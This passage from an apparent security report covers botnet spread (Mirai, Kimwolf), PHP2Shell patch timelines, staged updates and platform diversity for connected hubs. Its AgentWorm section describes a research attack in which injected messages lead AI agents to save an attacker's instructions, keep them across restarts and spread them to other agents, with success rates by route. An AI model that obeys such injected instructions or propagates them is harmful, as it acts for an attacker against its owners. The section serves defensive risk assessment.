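Mirai is the best-measured example of hijacked devices searching for others to infect. It infected ordinary connected cameras, video recorders and routers without AI agents. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) tracked it for seven months by recording its probes to 4.7 million monitored internet addresses.

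A device infected with Mirai tried random addresses and, when one answered, guessed passwords from a built-in list of factory logins. It reported any success to a server, and a separate program then logged in and installed Mirai. The first wave began on 1 August 2016. Within a minute, 834 devices were searching for others to infect. Mirai had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours. The researchers report that infections initially doubled every 75 minutes, more slowly than those of two older worms that attacked computers, Code Red (37 minutes) and Blaster (nine minutes).

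These figures don't fit a single doubling time. Doubling every 75 minutes would have added about 9% in nine minutes, but the number of infected devices rose thirteenfold. Over the rest of the 20 hours, it doubled fewer than three times, when that rate would have produced about 16 doublings. Somebody had run a two-hour scan from a single computer shortly before the outbreak and may have used it to make a list of targets, which could explain the fast start. If so, Mirai began with one attacker contacting known devices and became a chain of infections afterwards. The central installation program may then have slowed the spread, which is one of the researchers' explanations for the modest growth. An assessor who applied the 75-minute doubling time to a whole attack on hubs would badly underestimate the spread in the first ten minutes.

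Mirai also shows why a success rate should be reported with the number of attempts. On each visit, an infected device tried 10 logins picked at random from a list of 62. If a camera accepted exactly one login on the list, a single visit would have a 16% chance of finding it, and ten visits by different infected devices would have about an 83% chance.

The number of infected devices levelled off at 200,000–300,000 in September. At the end of November it briefly reached 600,000, after someone added an exploit for a flaw in the remote management of home routers. The new exploit raised K in the logistic equation. By late February 2017 the total had fallen to about 100,000. Deutsche Telekom had patched its customers' routers, and infections fell by 80% to 98% on three large networks in Colombia, Vietnam and Brazil, which suggests that some network operators had taken action. Restarting a device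 removed Mirai but didn't change the factory password that had let it in, so the device could be infected again.

Counting internet addresses would have exaggerated the botnet's size. The researchers saw Mirai's probes come from 55.4 million addresses, about 90 times the highest number of devices infected at once, partly because internet providers keep giving customers new addresses. They therefore counted the devices that were probing at the start of each hour.

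### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The botnets of 2025 and 2026 were larger and reached devices that Mirai's method could not. According to Palo Alto Networks Unit 42, a security research group, Aisuru began hijacking ordinary connected devices in August 2024, and the same operators began hijacking Android TV boxes around August 2025 using separate software called Kimwolf. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) had suggested in January that different groups ran them. ITPro's *2026 in IoT attacks* (2026) links Aisuru, which used home routers and surveillance cameras, to a record flood of traffic against Microsoft's Azure cloud in October 2025.

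A home router normally keeps strangers from contacting the devices behind it, so a scan of the internet would have missed most of the TV boxes. Kimwolf's operators got in through residential proxy services, which rent out the internet connections of ordinary households. The customer's traffic passes through a device in the house, often a phone or TV box whose owner doesn't know it contains proxy software. The services were supposed to stop customers from contacting other devices in the same home, but many did this poorly. Many TV boxes had also left the factory with a testing feature switched on, and it accepted commands without a password.

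A guest's phone can let an attacker into a home network. KrebsOnSecurity gives the example of a guest who joins the Wi-Fi with a phone that contains proxy software. An attacker rents the connection, searches the home network and infects a TV box and a digital photo frame, which stay infected after the guest leaves.

*A Broken System Fueling Botnets*, by the security company Synthient, puts the number of devices infected by the Kimwolf botnet at over two million. Synthient saw about 12 million Kimwolf addresses a week, or about six for every device. Once a vulnerable device had joined the largest proxy service, IPIDEA, Kimwolf found and infected it within minutes. According to Synthient's founder, after one attempt to shut down its control servers, Kimwolf grew back from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days, a rate of about 12 devices a second.

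Kimwolf could grow this fast because its operators searched for vulnerable devices centrally, through rented connections. The number of vulnerable devices in the proxy services, not the number already infected, limited its growth, so a logistic curve with a slow start would have been a poor forecast.

Synthient also found that 67% of the Android devices in IPIDEA's pool accepted commands without a password. KrebsOnSecurity described this as two-thirds of the exposed devices in the pool, which is a different and possibly much larger group. Synthient's scans found about six million vulnerable addresses, which is not a count of devices. That is far below the 67 million vulnerable devices suggested by applying the 67% to the more than 100 million connections IPIDEA advertised.

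A hub behind a home router is therefore reachable if another device in the house can pass on an attacker's messages and the hub accepts them. In the first example, the attacker could reach 6,000 of the 30,000 vulnerable hubs and take over an estimated 4,800. If proxy software gave access to all 30,000, the estimate would rise to 24,000. That is an upper limit, since most homes probably have no such software. The maker can lower this limit by designing the hub to require a login from every device, including those on the home network.

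Offices have the same problem. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported later in January that Spur, a company that tracks proxies, had found these services inside US Department of Defense networks. Spur's co-founder said the devices might be on separate parts of the network, where access to them would matter little.

IPIDEA blocked access to home networks on 28 December 2025. On 19 March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada took down servers and other infrastructure behind Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which had infected over three million devices in total (Tsvetkova, 2026, *US says it disrupted botnets that infected over 3 million devices worldwide*). But *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that a new version of Kimwolf had been running since February. It found its control servers through the Ethereum blockchain, a public record that no single company hosts. Palo Alto Networks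 Unit 42 discovered this version on 3 February and says its developers were responding to the December takedown attempts. Seizing servers interrupts an attack but leaves the devices vulnerable, so the assessor shouldn't lower K because of a takedown.

### AgentWorm

The infected devices in these botnets ran ordinary malicious code. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a message could spread among AI agents by persuading each one to adopt it. The tests used OpenClaw agents on a single computer in an isolated network, not hubs that control equipment. The message led an agent to save the attacker's instructions in its settings. The agent then followed them after every restart and passed them on to other agents in shared conversations.

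The researchers ran 2,250 trials, 50 for each combination of five models, three routes and three harmful tasks. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the instructions, carried out the task after a restart and passed the message on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% to 84% depending on the model. Attacks succeeded 82% of the time through an add-on, 55% through direct messages and 51% through web pages.

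These rates include up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight turns of conversation. The first attempt alone succeeded in 22% to 62% of trials. The first-attempt rates are therefore a better starting point for estimating the effect of a single message to each hub.

In a separate test of 90 chains, each up to five agents long, the average chain reached 4.8 agents through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages. Agents that passed on the message in their own words gradually weakened it, whereas an add-on or web page stays the same at every step.

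The researchers also adapted the attack to Hermes Agent, a separately developed program. The adapted attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% in the closest test on OpenClaw, so the difference in software made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

They then projected how the message would spread among 40,000 agents. Only one of the main inputs came from their experiments:

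| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 40,000 | Reported number of active OpenClaw copies, assumed to form one network |
| Other agents contacted per cycle | 5 | Assumed |
| Success rate | 40% to 84% | Measured in the laboratory |
| Infected agents cleaned per cycle | 5% or 50% | Assumed |

The infected share settles at 95% to 97% when 5% are cleaned per cycle, and at 37% to 58% when 50% are. The most easily persuaded model gets close to its final level in seven or eight cycles. A cycle is a round of contact between agents and has no fixed length in hours, so an operator can't use the projection to work out how quickly to respond.

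An outbreak grows if infected agents cause new infections faster than owners clean up the old ones. With 5% cleaned per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, so each infected agent needs to infect just over one other in that time, or just over 0.05 per cycle. Zhang and colleagues instead set the threshold at one new infection per infected agent per cycle, which is too high when agents recover this slowly. The five models started at between 2.0 and 4.2 new infections per infected agent per cycle, far above 0.05, so the paper's conclusion that the infection would persist holds under its assumptions.

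With heavier cleaning, whether the outbreak dies out also depends on how quickly owners clean newly infected agents. Suppose 100 agents are infected, each contacts one other per cycle, and 63% of the contacts succeed, causing 63 new infections. If owners clean half of the original 100 but none of the new ones, 113 agents are infected at the end of the cycle and the outbreak grows. If they also clean half of the new ones, about 82 are infected and it dies out. The paper's calculation corresponds to the second case, and its curve for one contact per cycle falls to zero.

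The assumption of five contacts is harder to defend. OpenClaw may have 40,000 active copies, but many owners probably never let theirs talk to strangers' agents. The researchers expect real outbreaks to be slower, because other messages would distract the agents, people might notice strange requests, and some owners would have changed the default settings.

One of those settings confines an agent's tools to an isolated area. When the researchers turned it on, the agent could not change its permanent settings and no attack succeeded. When they only blocked commands, the agents did not carry out the harmful tasks but still passed the message on. None of the 50 real-world configurations the researchers found on GitHub, a code-sharing site, had isolation switched on. If these were a random sample, at most about 6% of all owners would use it, but people who publish their settings may not be typical.

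For AI hubs, the number of contacts may be the easiest input to change. At a 63% success rate and with 5% of infected hubs cleaned per cycle, the outbreak would need about 0.08 contacts per hub per cycle to grow, or one every 12 or 13 cycles. Hubs that never exchange messages with other households' hubs are below that threshold whatever model they run. A maker that plans to let hubs join shared conversations or recommend add-ons to each other should estimate how many contacts this will create before releasing the feature.

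## Getting fixes installed before an exploit is used

The share of hubs running a vulnerable version starts to fall when the maker releases a patch. How fast it falls depends on a series of steps, several of which can stall, some long before the owner hears of the flaw.

### From a report to a restart

The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) describes the early stages of a fix. The maintainers of shared software decide whether a reported flaw is real, reproduce it on an isolated computer, write the fix in private, release the fixed version and only then publish the advisory. Users can therefore install the fix before attackers can learn about the flaw from the advisory.

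After a component is fixed, the hub's maker has to build it into its own software, test the result and send it out. Each hub then has to download the update and restart.

| Stage | Where it can stall in homes | Where it can stall in factories |
|---|---|---|
| Report | The finder doesn't know who really makes the hub | The hub maker and the machine builder each leave it to the other |
| Fix | The hub maker waits for a chip or library supplier | The same wait, plus work to keep old controllers compatible |
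| Testing | The maker has many hardware versions and connected devices to try | The plant wants its own test and has no spare production line |
| Release | The maker saves the fix for its next batch of features | The machine builder has to approve the update |
| Download | The hub is offline, or its owner has switched updates off | The hub's network has no internet connection |
| Restart | The hub waits for a quiet hour | The plant waits for a planned shutdown |

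The factor in the last row often determines when a factory can install a patch. If a plant stops for maintenance every 90 days and patches arrive at random times, the average wait is 45 days. If engineers also need 14 days for testing before they can use a shutdown, the average rises to 59 days. A designer can avoid much of this wait by letting the machine's own controller keep running on its last settings while the hub restarts.

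A patch usually has no effect until the program restarts, so the maker should track which version each hub is running, not which version it has downloaded.

### PHP2Shell in October 2026

PHP is a programming language used on about 70% of websites. It also runs the management pages of many network appliances and embedded devices, according to a security specialist in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. PHP2Shell is a pair of vulnerabilities in PHP itself. After certain serious errors, PHP could use half-prepared data or data left over from an earlier request, and an attacker could exploit this to run code on the server without logging in.

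The longest delay came before anyone had shown that an attack was possible. @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない* (2026) reports that a developer noticed signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while working through the results of a security audit. Nobody knew how to exploit it, so the team dealt with clearer problems first. The possible fixes also had drawbacks, such as breaking existing programs or making servers easier to crash. The team wanted unanimous agreement on a fix, and the work stalled. The PHP Foundation later called this a structural failure and is changing its procedures to allow majority votes.

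The security company Calif restarted the work when it reported a working line of attack on 11 August 2026, 12 days after starting an audit with OpenAI's models. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the problem separately and reported it on 24 August, according to OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026). The PHP team planned to release the patch on 22 October, about ten weeks after Calif's report.

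That plan failed in the last two days. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, so the team moved the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Calif published a video of its exploit by mistake. Then Chainguard, which had received the fixes in advance, released repaired software at 07:41 UTC, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). For more than six hours, attackers could study the fix while most users had nothing to install.

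PHP's *News Archive* (2026) explains that Linux distributors received early copies so that they could offer updated packages on release day. A hub maker that relies on a shared component should try to get on a list of early recipients, although each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

*AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes two companies that watched the attacks. Amazon found that someone had tried to attack one of its decoys on 17 October, four days before the patch. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by that night.

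Few of these attempts seem to have succeeded. About three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through Palo Alto firewalls with management pages open to the internet, though more may come to light. The number is low partly because servers place programs at random positions in memory, which makes this type of exploit unreliable, according to a researcher in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026). An insurer should therefore not estimate the number of claims from the number of attempts.

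Many administrators also struggled to find out whether their servers were safe. Rapid7's head of intelligence told ITPro that version numbers were unreliable and that outside scans produced both false positives and false negatives. Distributors often add a fix to an old version instead of moving to a new one, so a server that looks vulnerable may be patched. Hubs that report their version to the back end should therefore send the exact build.

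### How the unpatched share falls

A simple model divides the fleet into hubs that will never get the patch and hubs that will get it sooner or later:

u(t) = f + (1 − f) × 2^(−t/h)

Here u is the unpatched share t days after release, f is the share that nobody will ever patch, and h is the half-life, the time it takes half of the remaining patchable hubs to install the update. If f is 20% and h is 30 days, the unpatched share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 2^(−5/30) ≈ 91% on day 5 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 2^(−60/30) = 40% on day 60.

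The maker could spend its money to halve the half-life, perhaps with better reminders, or to halve the share of hubs that are abandoned, perhaps by replacing old ones.

| Days after release | No change (f = 20%, h = 30) | Half-life cut to 15 days | Abandoned share cut to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 83% | 90% |
| 30 | 60% | 40% | 55% |
| 60 | 40% | 25% | 33% |
| 90 | 30% | 21% | 21% |
| 180 | 21% | 20% | 11% |
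| 365 | 20% | 20% | 10% |

Shortening the half-life protects more hubs than reducing the abandoned share until day 90, after which reducing the abandoned share protects more. Neither change helps much against an exploit that arrives on day 5. That requires a much shorter half-life. A half-life of one day, for example, would leave about 23% of hubs unpatched on day 5.

The formula suits homes better than factories. If many factories have 90-day maintenance cycles that start on different dates, their unpatched share falls at a constant rate until day 90.

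Finding both numbers takes two counts of unpatched hubs, made at different times. In the OpenClaw scans, about 78% of active copies appeared to be out of date some 11 days after the patch. That would fit a half-life of 31 days if every owner eventually updated, but it would also fit a shorter half-life with many abandoned copies. Suppose the maker finds that 40% of hubs have the patch on day 30 and 60% have it on day 60. The second 30 days added half as many hubs as the first, so the half-life is 30 days. Half of the patchable hubs install the update in one half-life, so the 40% patched by day 30 are half of the patchable hubs. That means 80% of the fleet is patchable and 20% is abandoned.

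No maker of AI hubs appears to publish such counts, so the best recent evidence on abandoned software comes from PHP, which runs mostly on web servers. The PHP project no longer supports version 8.1 or earlier. According to Protos' *Remotely exploitable PHP bug found on 70% of world’s websites*, 27% of PHP sites still used version 7 and 7.7% used version 5. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026) reports that nearly 73% used unsupported versions. Versions 8.0 and 8.1 may explain part of the difference, since the Protos percentages don't include them, but the Tom's Hardware article doesn't explain its figure.

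Some distributors still patch unsupported versions, and PHP took the unusual step of publishing minimal fixes for versions 7.4 to 8.1. A better estimate of f would therefore count only the servers that will get no fix from anyone. Protos cites an estimate of more than 800,000 of these. Estimates of all exposed servers range from about two million to over five million, according to Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*. These figures would put f between 16% and 40%, though the range is rough because the estimates probably come from different scans.

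Support for a hub's components can end well before the hub wears out. PHP 8.2 loses support on 31 December 2026, about four years after its release. A hub launched with that version in early 2023 and used for ten years would spend its last six without official PHP fixes unless its maker upgraded PHP. Danfoss's refrigeration controllers were likewise out of support by the time of the French attack. Buyers should therefore ask when support ends for the main components as well as for the hub itself.

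When support for a model ends, the share of its hubs that never get a fix rises to 100% for every flaw found afterwards. The maker can offer replacements, pay for further fixes or restrict what the old hubs accept from outside. Disconnecting them from the back end might leave a household unable to control its heating.

### How soon exploits arrive

The security company VulnCheck catalogues vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It identified 495 new cases in the first half of 2026. Its report *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) groups them by the time between each flaw's publication and the earliest evidence of exploitation.

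| Earliest evidence of exploitation | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year later | 148 | 30% |

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. The share exploited on or before publication day also fell, from 29% to 23%. More than half of the cases still began after the first month, when the share of hubs that are abandoned matters more and more.

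Google's figures look far more alarming. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives a mean time to exploit of 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that, on average, exploitation began before the patch was released. Kutscher (2026) concludes in *M-Trends 2026* that exploitation before a patch is now routine.

A mean of −7 days alone doesn't prove that. Suppose attackers begin exploiting nine flaws ten days after the patch and one flaw 160 days before it. The mean is −7 days, but owners had ten days to install the patch for nine of the ten flaws. To plan its response, a maker needs to know how many exploits begin on each day before or after the patch, which can't be worked out from the mean.

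Both sets of figures leave out the flaws that nobody exploits. VulnCheck added only about 1.4 exploited flaws for every 100 published in the half-year. The figures also depend on who was watching for attacks. For the same six months, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counted 239 exploited flaws and CISA listed 82. The recorded date is the day somebody found evidence of exploitation, so the attack may have started earlier.

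The fall in the median may also exaggerate how much faster attackers have become. The number of published flaws grew by 45% compared with the previous six months, so more of the exploited flaws will be recent even if attackers take just as long to exploit each one. A third of VulnCheck's cases were in website management systems, and flaws in hubs may follow a different pattern.

Still, the table allows a rough calculation if we assume that a hub flaw follows VulnCheck's timing, that the patch comes out on publication day, and that exploits in the two middle rows arrive on days 15 and 120. If 20% of hubs are abandoned and the rest are patched with a 30-day half-life, about 49% of the fleet would still be unpatched, on average, when exploitation began. Halving the half-life alone would reduce this to 45%, and halving the abandoned share alone would reduce it to 43%. With a one-day half-life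 and only 5% abandoned, it would be 27%. Faster patching can't bring it below 23%, because in that share of cases the exploit was already in use when the flaw became public.

According to Garrity, CISA's guidance now recommends patching in as little as three days in some cases where there is evidence of exploitation. To patch 90% of the patchable hubs within three days, the number still unpatched would have to halve about every 22 hours. A maker is unlikely to achieve that if owners have to install updates themselves.

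### AI on both sides of the race

AI found the PHP flaw quickly, but the repair took months. UA.News' *AI found a longstanding PHP vulnerability; patch released early*, which summarises a TIME article, describes how a Wiz researcher asked an AI agent to check whether a known weakness in one website program also worked on another. Eight hours later the agent reported that it didn't, but that it had found a problem in PHP, which the researcher first assumed was a mistake. Wiz's specialists needed several more days to understand and reproduce the flaw, and about 15 people from Wiz and Calif then spent several weeks finding the common cause and preparing a fix.

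Attackers can use similar tools. Calif's researcher said he had used no special models and nothing unavailable to other people. This makes the 2024 decision to postpone the repair look worse, because that decision relied on nobody having found a way to attack. A hub maker should re-examine the flaws it once set aside as too difficult to exploit, starting with those in components that every hub shares.

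AI also produces many exploits that don't work. VulnCheck tracked over 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities catalogued in 2025, 16.5% more than the year before. Its *real world exploit report* (2026) links much of the growth to AI-generated code, some of which is useless or misleading. TechRadar's expert made the same complaint about the public exploits for PHP2Shell, though he expected them to improve.

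Garrity looked for signs that flaws found with AI are more dangerous. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general. He concludes that the danger has been overhyped so far. But his data cover only flaws that researchers disclosed and credited to AI. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to announce it, so the 1.3% is weak evidence of how attackers use these tools. His figures also end before PHP2Shell.

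Defenders have to sort through more reports. According to @IT, since July the PHP team had published 15 vulnerabilities and dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The team used AI to check reports and reproduce attacks, while people judged the results and decided on the repair. Wiz also used Google's Gemini to check the patch. This case therefore provides more evidence about AI that tests patches than about AI that writes them. Writing code faster would not have settled the 2024 argument over which drawbacks to accept.

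It is also hard to tell how much the patch helped attackers. A security executive told ITPro that attackers had enough information to start reverse-engineering the fix by the time the advisory appeared, and Amazon saw new exploits within hours of the release. But attackers also had Calif's video, and at least one person had tried an exploit on 17 October, before any fix was public.

In the model, an attacker who needs 60 days to turn a patch into an exploit finds 40% of the example fleet still unpatched. If AI cuts that work to five days, the attacker finds 91% unpatched. AI can also help the maker write and test a patch sooner, but it does little to speed up installation on hubs that are switched off or waiting for a factory shutdown.

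### Automatic updates and their main weakness

Automatic updates shorten the time between a fix's release and its installation. If 20% of a fleet of 50,000 hubs are abandoned and never get the fix, and the number of other hubs without it halves every 30 days, about 45,600 hubs would still be vulnerable five days after release. If automatic updates cut the abandoned share to 5% and the halving time to one day, about 4,000 would still be vulnerable. Most households will never read a security advisory, so I expect few other measures to help as much.

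The main objection is that a mistake or an intruder at the shared update service can affect every hub at once.

The security company CrowdStrike made such a mistake on 19 July 2024, when it sent a faulty update to its protection software on Windows computers. The computers crashed and could not restart normally. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled about 8.5 million machines. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The company had sent this type of update to all its customers at once, and it introduced staged releases afterwards.

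An attacker can also put malicious code into software that others install. In 2021 intruders added two back doors to PHP's source code, under the names of its founder and another leading developer. OpenNET's *Отчёт о компрометации git-репозитория и базы пользователей проекта PHP* reports that they probably got in through a server with old, unpatched software. The developers discovered the changes and moved the code elsewhere.

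A more recent case involved LiteLLM, a program that developers use to connect their software to language models. Head Topics' *AI Accelerates PHP2Shell Exploit Discovery and Defense* (2026) mentions a compromised release that spread information-stealing software through trusted channels, but gives no number of victims. A maker that automatically built each new LiteLLM release into its hubs could have passed the malicious code to its customers.

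Switching off automatic updates would not remove this risk, because an owner who installs updates by hand gets the same malicious release later. The delay helps if someone else discovers the problem in the meantime. A maker can get most of that benefit by sending each update to a small part of the fleet first.

### A release to 1%, 10% and 100%

Suppose a maker with 50,000 hubs sends a patch to 1% of them on Monday, to 10% on Tuesday and to the rest on Thursday. The patch has a fault that disables every hub that installs it.

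| Hubs updated in total | Day of release | Hubs disabled if the maker stops here | Hubs still without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (1%) | Monday | 500 | 49,500 |
| 5,000 (10%) | Tuesday | 5,000 | 45,000 |
| 50,000 (100%) | Thursday | 50,000 | 0 |

The maker keeps the faulty patch off 49,500 hubs if it notices the fault on Monday, and off 45,000 if the fault takes a day and a half to appear. If the patch is sound, the delay leaves 4,500 hubs unprotected for an extra day and 45,000 for an extra three days, a total of 139,500 hub-days.

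Whether staging is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is during the wait. Suppose one update in 100 has such a fault and the maker always catches it on Monday. Staging then saves an average of 495 hubs per release. If an attacker strikes on Wednesday, can reach 20% of the 45,000 unpatched hubs and succeeds on 80% of those, the attack compromises 7,200 hubs that the delay left exposed. Staging therefore loses more hubs than it saves, on average, if the chance of such an attack is above 495 ÷ 7,200, or about 7%.

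This assumes a hijacked hub is no worse than a disabled one. If a hijacked hub is ten times worse, because it can unlock a door, the balance falls to 0.7%. A maker should therefore use slower stages for ordinary updates and much shorter ones for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, perhaps two hours for the 1% and four for the 10%. Two hours would be enough to catch a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed computers almost at once, but not one that slowly fills a hub's memory.

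The first 500 hubs should also resemble the whole fleet. If 35,000 hubs are an older model and 15,000 a newer one, the maker should pick 350 of the older and 150 of the newer at random. Employees' hubs are convenient to update first, but may all be the latest model. Each hub should keep its previous software and return to it if the new version fails to start, so a bad update doesn't require a technician's visit.

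Staging gives less protection against an intruder. Malicious code can stay inactive until the last stage is over, and someone who controls the update service can skip the stages. To make this harder, the maker can require two people to approve each release and keep the key that signs updates on a separate system. The hubs themselves can enforce the waiting times, making exceptions only for emergency patches signed with a second key that the ordinary update service doesn't hold.

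## Deciding whether to run one platform or several

An intruder at one maker's update service can't send software to hubs that another maker updates. A shop chain with two makes of hub might therefore lose the hubs in half its branches instead of all. But it would also have two products to patch and configure. Security specialists have argued for more than 20 years about whether several platforms are safer than one.

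### The case for several platforms

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) made the best-known argument for diversity in *CyberInsecurity*. They were writing about ordinary computers, when nearly all home and office machines ran Microsoft Windows. They worried about two kinds of attack. An attack on something unique and essential, such as air traffic control, could harm a whole country, but governments know where these targets are and can concentrate money and experts on them. The other kind is cascade failure, in which each hijacked computer attacks the next. Cascades spread most easily among ordinary owners, who have powerful machines and little training.

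A second, identical hub protects a shop against a broken power supply, but an exploit that works on the first hub will work on the backup too. Geer and colleagues concluded that only different kinds of machine could keep part of a system running during a cascade.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" (2003) proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or a government. It also called for Microsoft to publish the technical details other companies needed to build compatible products, because customers who can't move their files and programs can't switch. Hub owners have the same problem if their locks and heaters work with only one brand of hub.

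The report went too far in claiming that the 50% cap would make the risk of monoculture moot, since one flaw could still affect half the machines. Its estimate that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as rival systems is also weak, because it assumes that flaws increase with the square of the amount of code. The publisher, a trade association, had long opposed Microsoft in antitrust cases, although it says the authors reached their conclusions independently. The argument about spare machines doesn't depend on either claim or on the publisher's impartiality.

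A common product also attracts more attackers and lets infections spread faster. Freedom to Tinker (2004) called this the "monoculture penalty". A chain could avoid some of this penalty by choosing one rare platform for all its shops. One exploit could still compromise every hub, but fewer attackers would have a reason to develop it.

Under the small-exploit principle in *Vulnerability Abundance*, the number of exploits an attacker needs depends on how many platforms dominate the market, not on how many vulnerabilities exist. Attackers use few of the known vulnerabilities. By the end of 2025, CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities had 1,484 entries, less than 0.75% of the more than 200,000 published.

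The principle doesn't depend on the paper's proof that vulnerabilities are infinite, which relies on a program written to produce new flaws every time it runs. According to the paper, someone might still find and fix every flaw in a particular well-made program.

Running several platforms raises an attacker's costs. In the earlier example, a $200,000 exploit cost the attacker $20 for each of 10,000 identical hubs. If the hubs are split equally between four platforms that each need a separate $200,000 exploit, the cost rises to $80 per hub. That could make the attack unprofitable, but only if few other people use those platforms. An operator that buys four popular brands shares them with millions of other customers, and the attacker can spread the cost over all those customers.

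### The case for one well-kept platform

Bruce Schneier, one of the 2003 authors, had partly changed his mind by 2010. In "Software Monoculture", a post on his blog, Schneier on Security, he still called monoculture dangerous but found several flaws in the original argument.

Computers vary more than crops do. Two computers with the same operating system may have different firewalls, settings, patches and antivirus programs. Schneier estimated that the Storm worm had infected 1–10 million computers out of more than a billion possible targets, or at most about 1%. This is less reassuring for hubs, which may vary much less because a maker may ship them all with the same settings and update them on the same day.

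The 2003 report also played down the cost of diversity. Running two operating systems doesn't cost twice as much as running one, since some of the knowledge overlaps, but it does take more expertise. Schneier thought one system "locked down by experts" was far safer than two set up by less skilled staff.

Patching several platforms also takes longer. Suppose a team needs five days to test and install a patch on one platform. If four platforms contain the same faulty library and the team patches them one at a time, it finishes the last one on day 20. The average hub waits 12.5 days, compared with five if all the hubs ran on one platform.

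Schneier also argued that two platforms are "little better than one". Buyers of operating systems have only a few to choose from, whereas South American farmers have hundreds of varieties of potato. Bradner (2004) had similarly argued that ten vendors that shared no code would leave only about 10% of an organisation's machines at risk from one flaw, but he thought it almost impossible to find more than three. Many more companies sell hubs, although some brands share hardware, software or servers.

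Finally, Schneier considered a mixed network less secure because an attacker can pick its weakest part. This is true when one machine gives access to the others. Suppose a building has two makes of hub on one network, and either can control every lock. If each has a 1% chance of being compromised, the building's chance is about 2%. Two separate buildings don't have this problem, so an operator that wants two makes should put them at different sites and keep their networks apart.

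One reader replied that an individual farmer can grow a single variety as long as other farmers grow different ones. Similarly, a shop chain that runs one platform does little harm to a country's food supply if its competitors use others, though the chain itself could lose all its freezers at once. A regulator and an operator can therefore reasonably reach different conclusions about the same fleet. Another reader recalled that when a faulty McAfee antivirus update disabled his organisation's Windows computers, its few Linux and Mac machines helped it get through the outage.

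In Geer and Aucsmith's *Monoculture* (2003), Dave Aucsmith defended uniformity by comparing computers to aircraft. An airline standardises its fleet to save money on purchases, operations and maintenance, rather than buying as many types of aircraft as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. This is a good argument that uniformity is cheaper, but it doesn't show that uniformity is safer.

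Identical machines can also help defend one another. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposed that copies of the same program watch together for flaws and attacks and warn the rest. A warning from one attacked hub could then protect thousands of others if it reached them before the attacker did.

### Which attacks each kind of diversity stops

The two sides are partly talking about different attacks. Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, not to be confused with Bruce Schneier, reported on a workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put almost the same software on all its new desktop computers. The report separates three kinds of attack:

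- A configuration attack uses a mistake by whoever set up the machine. One standard configuration, prepared by experts, prevents many of these.
- A technology attack uses a programming or design error. A monoculture is especially vulnerable to this kind.
- A trust attack starts from one compromised machine and uses the access that other machines give it. Diversity can make this worse, because the attacker has more kinds of machine to try.

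The workshop recommended going ahead with the single platform and adding small random differences to each copy of its software. *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) later called this combination "a very sensible defense". The advice relies on configuration attacks being common. The participants believed they were, but had no data on how often each kind of attack occurred. They also expected attackers to turn to technology attacks once configuration attacks no longer worked.

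The usual way to add random differences is to change where the parts of a program sit in memory each time it starts, the defence that made the PHP exploits unreliable. An exploit built for one layout will usually crash a program with another. If there are 1,000 equally likely layouts and an attacker sends an exploit for one of them to 10,000 hubs, it would take over about ten and might crash the rest. This is much better than losing control of them all, but thousands of homes could still lose heating. If a crashed hub restarts with a new layout, the attacker can also try again, and after about 700 attempts the chance of having taken over any one hub would reach 50%.

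The table compares this method with other kinds of diversity.

| What differs between hubs | What it can stop | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | An exploit for a flaw in one vendor's own code | Flaws in components, servers or installers that the vendors share |
| Program layout | Exploits that depend on positions in memory | Missing permission checks, stolen passwords, prompt injection |
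| Settings | Exploits that need a feature some hubs have switched off | Flaws in features that every hub uses |
| Keys and passwords | Reuse of a secret taken from one hub | Software flaws, or an intruder in the back end |
| AI model | Injected text that works on only one model | Text that works on several models, and flaws in the tools around them |

Most operators should choose one carefully tested configuration and change it only where a site needs something different, because varying the settings gives staff more combinations to check, and one of them may be unsafe. But every hub should have its own keys and passwords. A maker can arrange this on a single platform, so staff don't have to learn a second product.

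Having one group manage all the hubs can also cancel the benefit of using different vendors. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) warns that diverse software may share a problem if the same group designs or configures it.

### Vulnerabilities shared between operating systems

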